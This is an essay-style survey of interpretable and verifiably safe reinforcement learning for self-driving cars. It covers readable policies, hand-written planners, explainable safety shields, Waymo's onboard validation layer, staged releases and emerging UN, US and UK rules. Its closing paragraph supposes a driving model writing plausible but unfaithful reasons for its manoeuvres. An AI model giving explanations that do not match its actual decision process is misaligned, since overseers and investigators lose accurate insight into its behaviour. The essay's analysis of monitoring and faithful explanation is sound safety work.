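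Delaying a software update can do harm in self-driving cars too. If the old software has a known fault that injures people and the new release fixes it, another month with the old software may do more harm than a possible new fault.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models people can read for important decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Readable models provide their own faithful explanations. She defines an explanation of a black box as a second model that imitates most of what the original does. The second model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. Developers looking for a fault also have two models to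 check.

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be unreadable to be accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but three simple rules based on age and past crimes are about as accurate. In a project on electrical failures in New York, switching algorithms changed accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped her team more, because it exposed false assumptions and errors in the data.

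Her argument about imperfect copies applies well to surrogate policies, such as a decision tree that wrongly shows a car stopping for school buses. It applies less well to explanations that cover only part of a policy but describe that part exactly. STACHE, for example, leaves out most of a taxi agent's policy but finds the exact set of states in which the agent would choose the same action.

Rudin's examples mostly come from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the inputs are often meaningful quantities such as a person's age. She accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, but thinks developers can build some readability into image models too. Critics could object that a readable policy would play or drive worse, and researchers have recently tested this.

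### How well readable policies play and drive

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks. The policies included decision trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. The team rewrote them as plain line-by-line programs and used each program's size and running time to estimate how hard it would be for a person to follow.

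The small policies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, where the input was 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none solved Seaquest, where the input was 180 numbers. The best compromise between readability and score was a tree in Pong and a small network in a lunar landing game. A readable policy for Seaquest may still be possible, because the largest trees had only 128 nodes and just 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games.

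These Atari policies also started from a list of objects, so something else had to find the objects on the screen. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to turn Atari screens into 16 features, then trains a decision tree on those features. A rule such as "if feature 7 is above 0.3, go left" is easy to follow, but a developer still has to work out what feature 7 represents. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses readable rules to choose which of several learned skills controls the agent. A developer can see why the agent switched skills, but not how the active skill chooses its actions.

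*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested 16 hand-written planners for driving. Each replaced the planner in UniAD, a learned model that turns camera images into a planned path, while the part that detects objects and forecasts their movement stayed the same. The best replacement first searches for a drivable route around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the car's steering and speed to avoid the forecast positions of moving vehicles.

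In a simulator that inserts extra cars into reconstructions of real drives, this planner scored 41.8 out of 100, while UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the 16 planners beat UniAD's and seven did worse. With a stationary car in the scene, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. There was no gain against cars that steered towards the automated car, because the forecasts didn't include the turn.

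Replacing the planner also helped locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same detections and forecasts, so the fault was in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not identify which part had failed.

UniAD's planner learned from human driving, not by RL, but Look's results on a second benchmark, nuPlan, allow a comparison with an RL planner. Given exact object positions and a detailed map, the best rule-based planner scored 90.0 and the RL planner CaRL scored 91.3. However, *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners lost their advantage when the simulated traffic reacted more realistically, while learned planners improved. Look's simulator also inserts no pedestrians and doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

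The reply to Rudin is therefore only partly right. In these tests, hand-written planning lowered performance only slightly and sometimes improved it, so her advice looks practical for that part of a car. But all the planners in the camera-based tests depended on a neural network to find the other vehicles, and a developer who used one of these planners would still have to explain or check that network.

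### Shields that explain themselves

A shield can prevent harm even if nobody understands the policy, because it checks each action before the agent takes it. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings and a definition of what counts as unsafe. For each action, they calculate the risk that something unsafe happens within h steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards:

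risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the risk that remains from s′ under the safest choices. Suppose that keeping speed has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a 1% risk and a 10% chance of leading to a state with a 50% risk. The risk of keeping speed is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%, so a shield with a 5% limit would block it. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

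A shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions, which is almost as hard to read as the policy. Rieder and colleagues turn it into small decision trees that answer questions in stages. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the car may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
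2. The second tree permits only braking, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. A third diagram shows the consequence of keeping speed. The car would reach position 5, and even braking from there would end in a collision within two steps.

For a simulated three-lane highway where the car can change its speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-stage tree had 57 and the second-stage trees averaged 45. Rieder and colleagues measure how easy the explanations are to understand by tree size, and leave a user study to future work.

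The first-stage tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, which avoids Rudin's objection to approximate copies. However, the trees explain why the shield blocked an action, not why the agent chose it. If the shield keeps blocking the same action, the policy may have a fault, but a developer still has to find the cause.

How well a shield works depends on its model and its definition of "unsafe", and that definition is as hard to write for a shield as for a proof. A shield that prevents only collisions would let a car drive past a stopped school bus whenever the road was clear.

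### Waymo's onboard check

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks the path proposed by the driving software against physical limits and traffic laws. If the path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo introduced the layer because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands makes its decisions.

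The layer is based on AI, and Waymo says it uses techniques such as RL, so it lacks the guarantees of a shield that researchers compute from an exact model. Its value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the driving software. If the software proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the layer independently misses one such path in 100, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles. If both misread the road in the same way, the layer could miss nearly all of these paths. Waymo gives no figures for how often both fail together, and its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes that autumn.

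Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, as saying that purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standards at its scale. Competitors such as Tesla and Wayve are building such systems. Waymo has more experience with driverless operation than most companies, but Axios points out that it also benefits commercially if regulators adopt its standards.

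### Restricted domains and gradual release

A company can also limit where its cars drive. For example, it can keep them away from schools at the start and end of the school day without knowing why they mishandle buses. Lower speeds help with faults that nobody has discovered, since halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Gradual release limits how many people a new fault affects. For example, a fleet might drive two million miles a week, and a new release might have a fault that causes one incident every 100,000 miles. If engineers recognise the problem after three incidents and need another week to withdraw the software, releasing it to every car will lead to about 23 incidents. Releasing it to only 5% of the fleet will lead to about four, though the engineers will take three weeks to notice the pattern instead of one day.

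The small trial works poorly for rare faults. A fault that causes one incident every 10 million miles would appear in it about once every 100 weeks. By then, the company would probably have installed the software on every car.

Explanations can make these safeguards more precise. If an explanation suggests that a car forgets a police officer's instruction once the officer is out of sight, developers can test for this, add a rule to the shield and watch for the behaviour during a limited release. If the explanation is wrong, the developers lose some time, but the speed limits and the limited release still protect people.

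### What the rules require before release

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. They must show that their test methods are credible, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and that it performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also monitor the cars in service, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

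The central document is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to the UN meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. None of these accounts lists explanations of individual driving decisions as a requirement. A manufacturer could include explanations as evidence in its safety case, but omitting them would not by itself break any of the listed rules.

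The rules come in two forms, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which concerns vehicle approval. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve each model before sale. States can require permits, as California does for driverless cars. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew a streamlined version of its crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles. NHTSA asked for views on the draft UN rules in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to inform possible US action.

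In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a document to a UN working group that may indicate where American policy is heading. Its potential chapters include the safety case, work zones, data monitoring and considerations for driverless deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). None of the chapter titles mentions explaining a car's decisions.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test for authorising a self-driving vehicle is whether it can travel safely and legally without human control. The standard of safety is that of careful and competent human drivers. The test concerns how the vehicle drives, not whether anyone can explain its decisions. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes Britain's work on the UN requirements for recorded data.

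Recorded data can show that a car detected a school bus, stopped and then drove on. To learn why it drove on, investigators may have to rerun the software with the bus in a different place, which requires access to the exact version the car was using.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that developers design AI systems to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions, so that known risks do not return. The recommendation is not legally binding. If a government made it law without also requiring companies to test whether the explanations are faithful, a company might comply by having its driving model write a plausible reason for every manoeuvre. A more useful rule would require the company to change the stated cause in a simulator and report whether the car still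 did the same thing.
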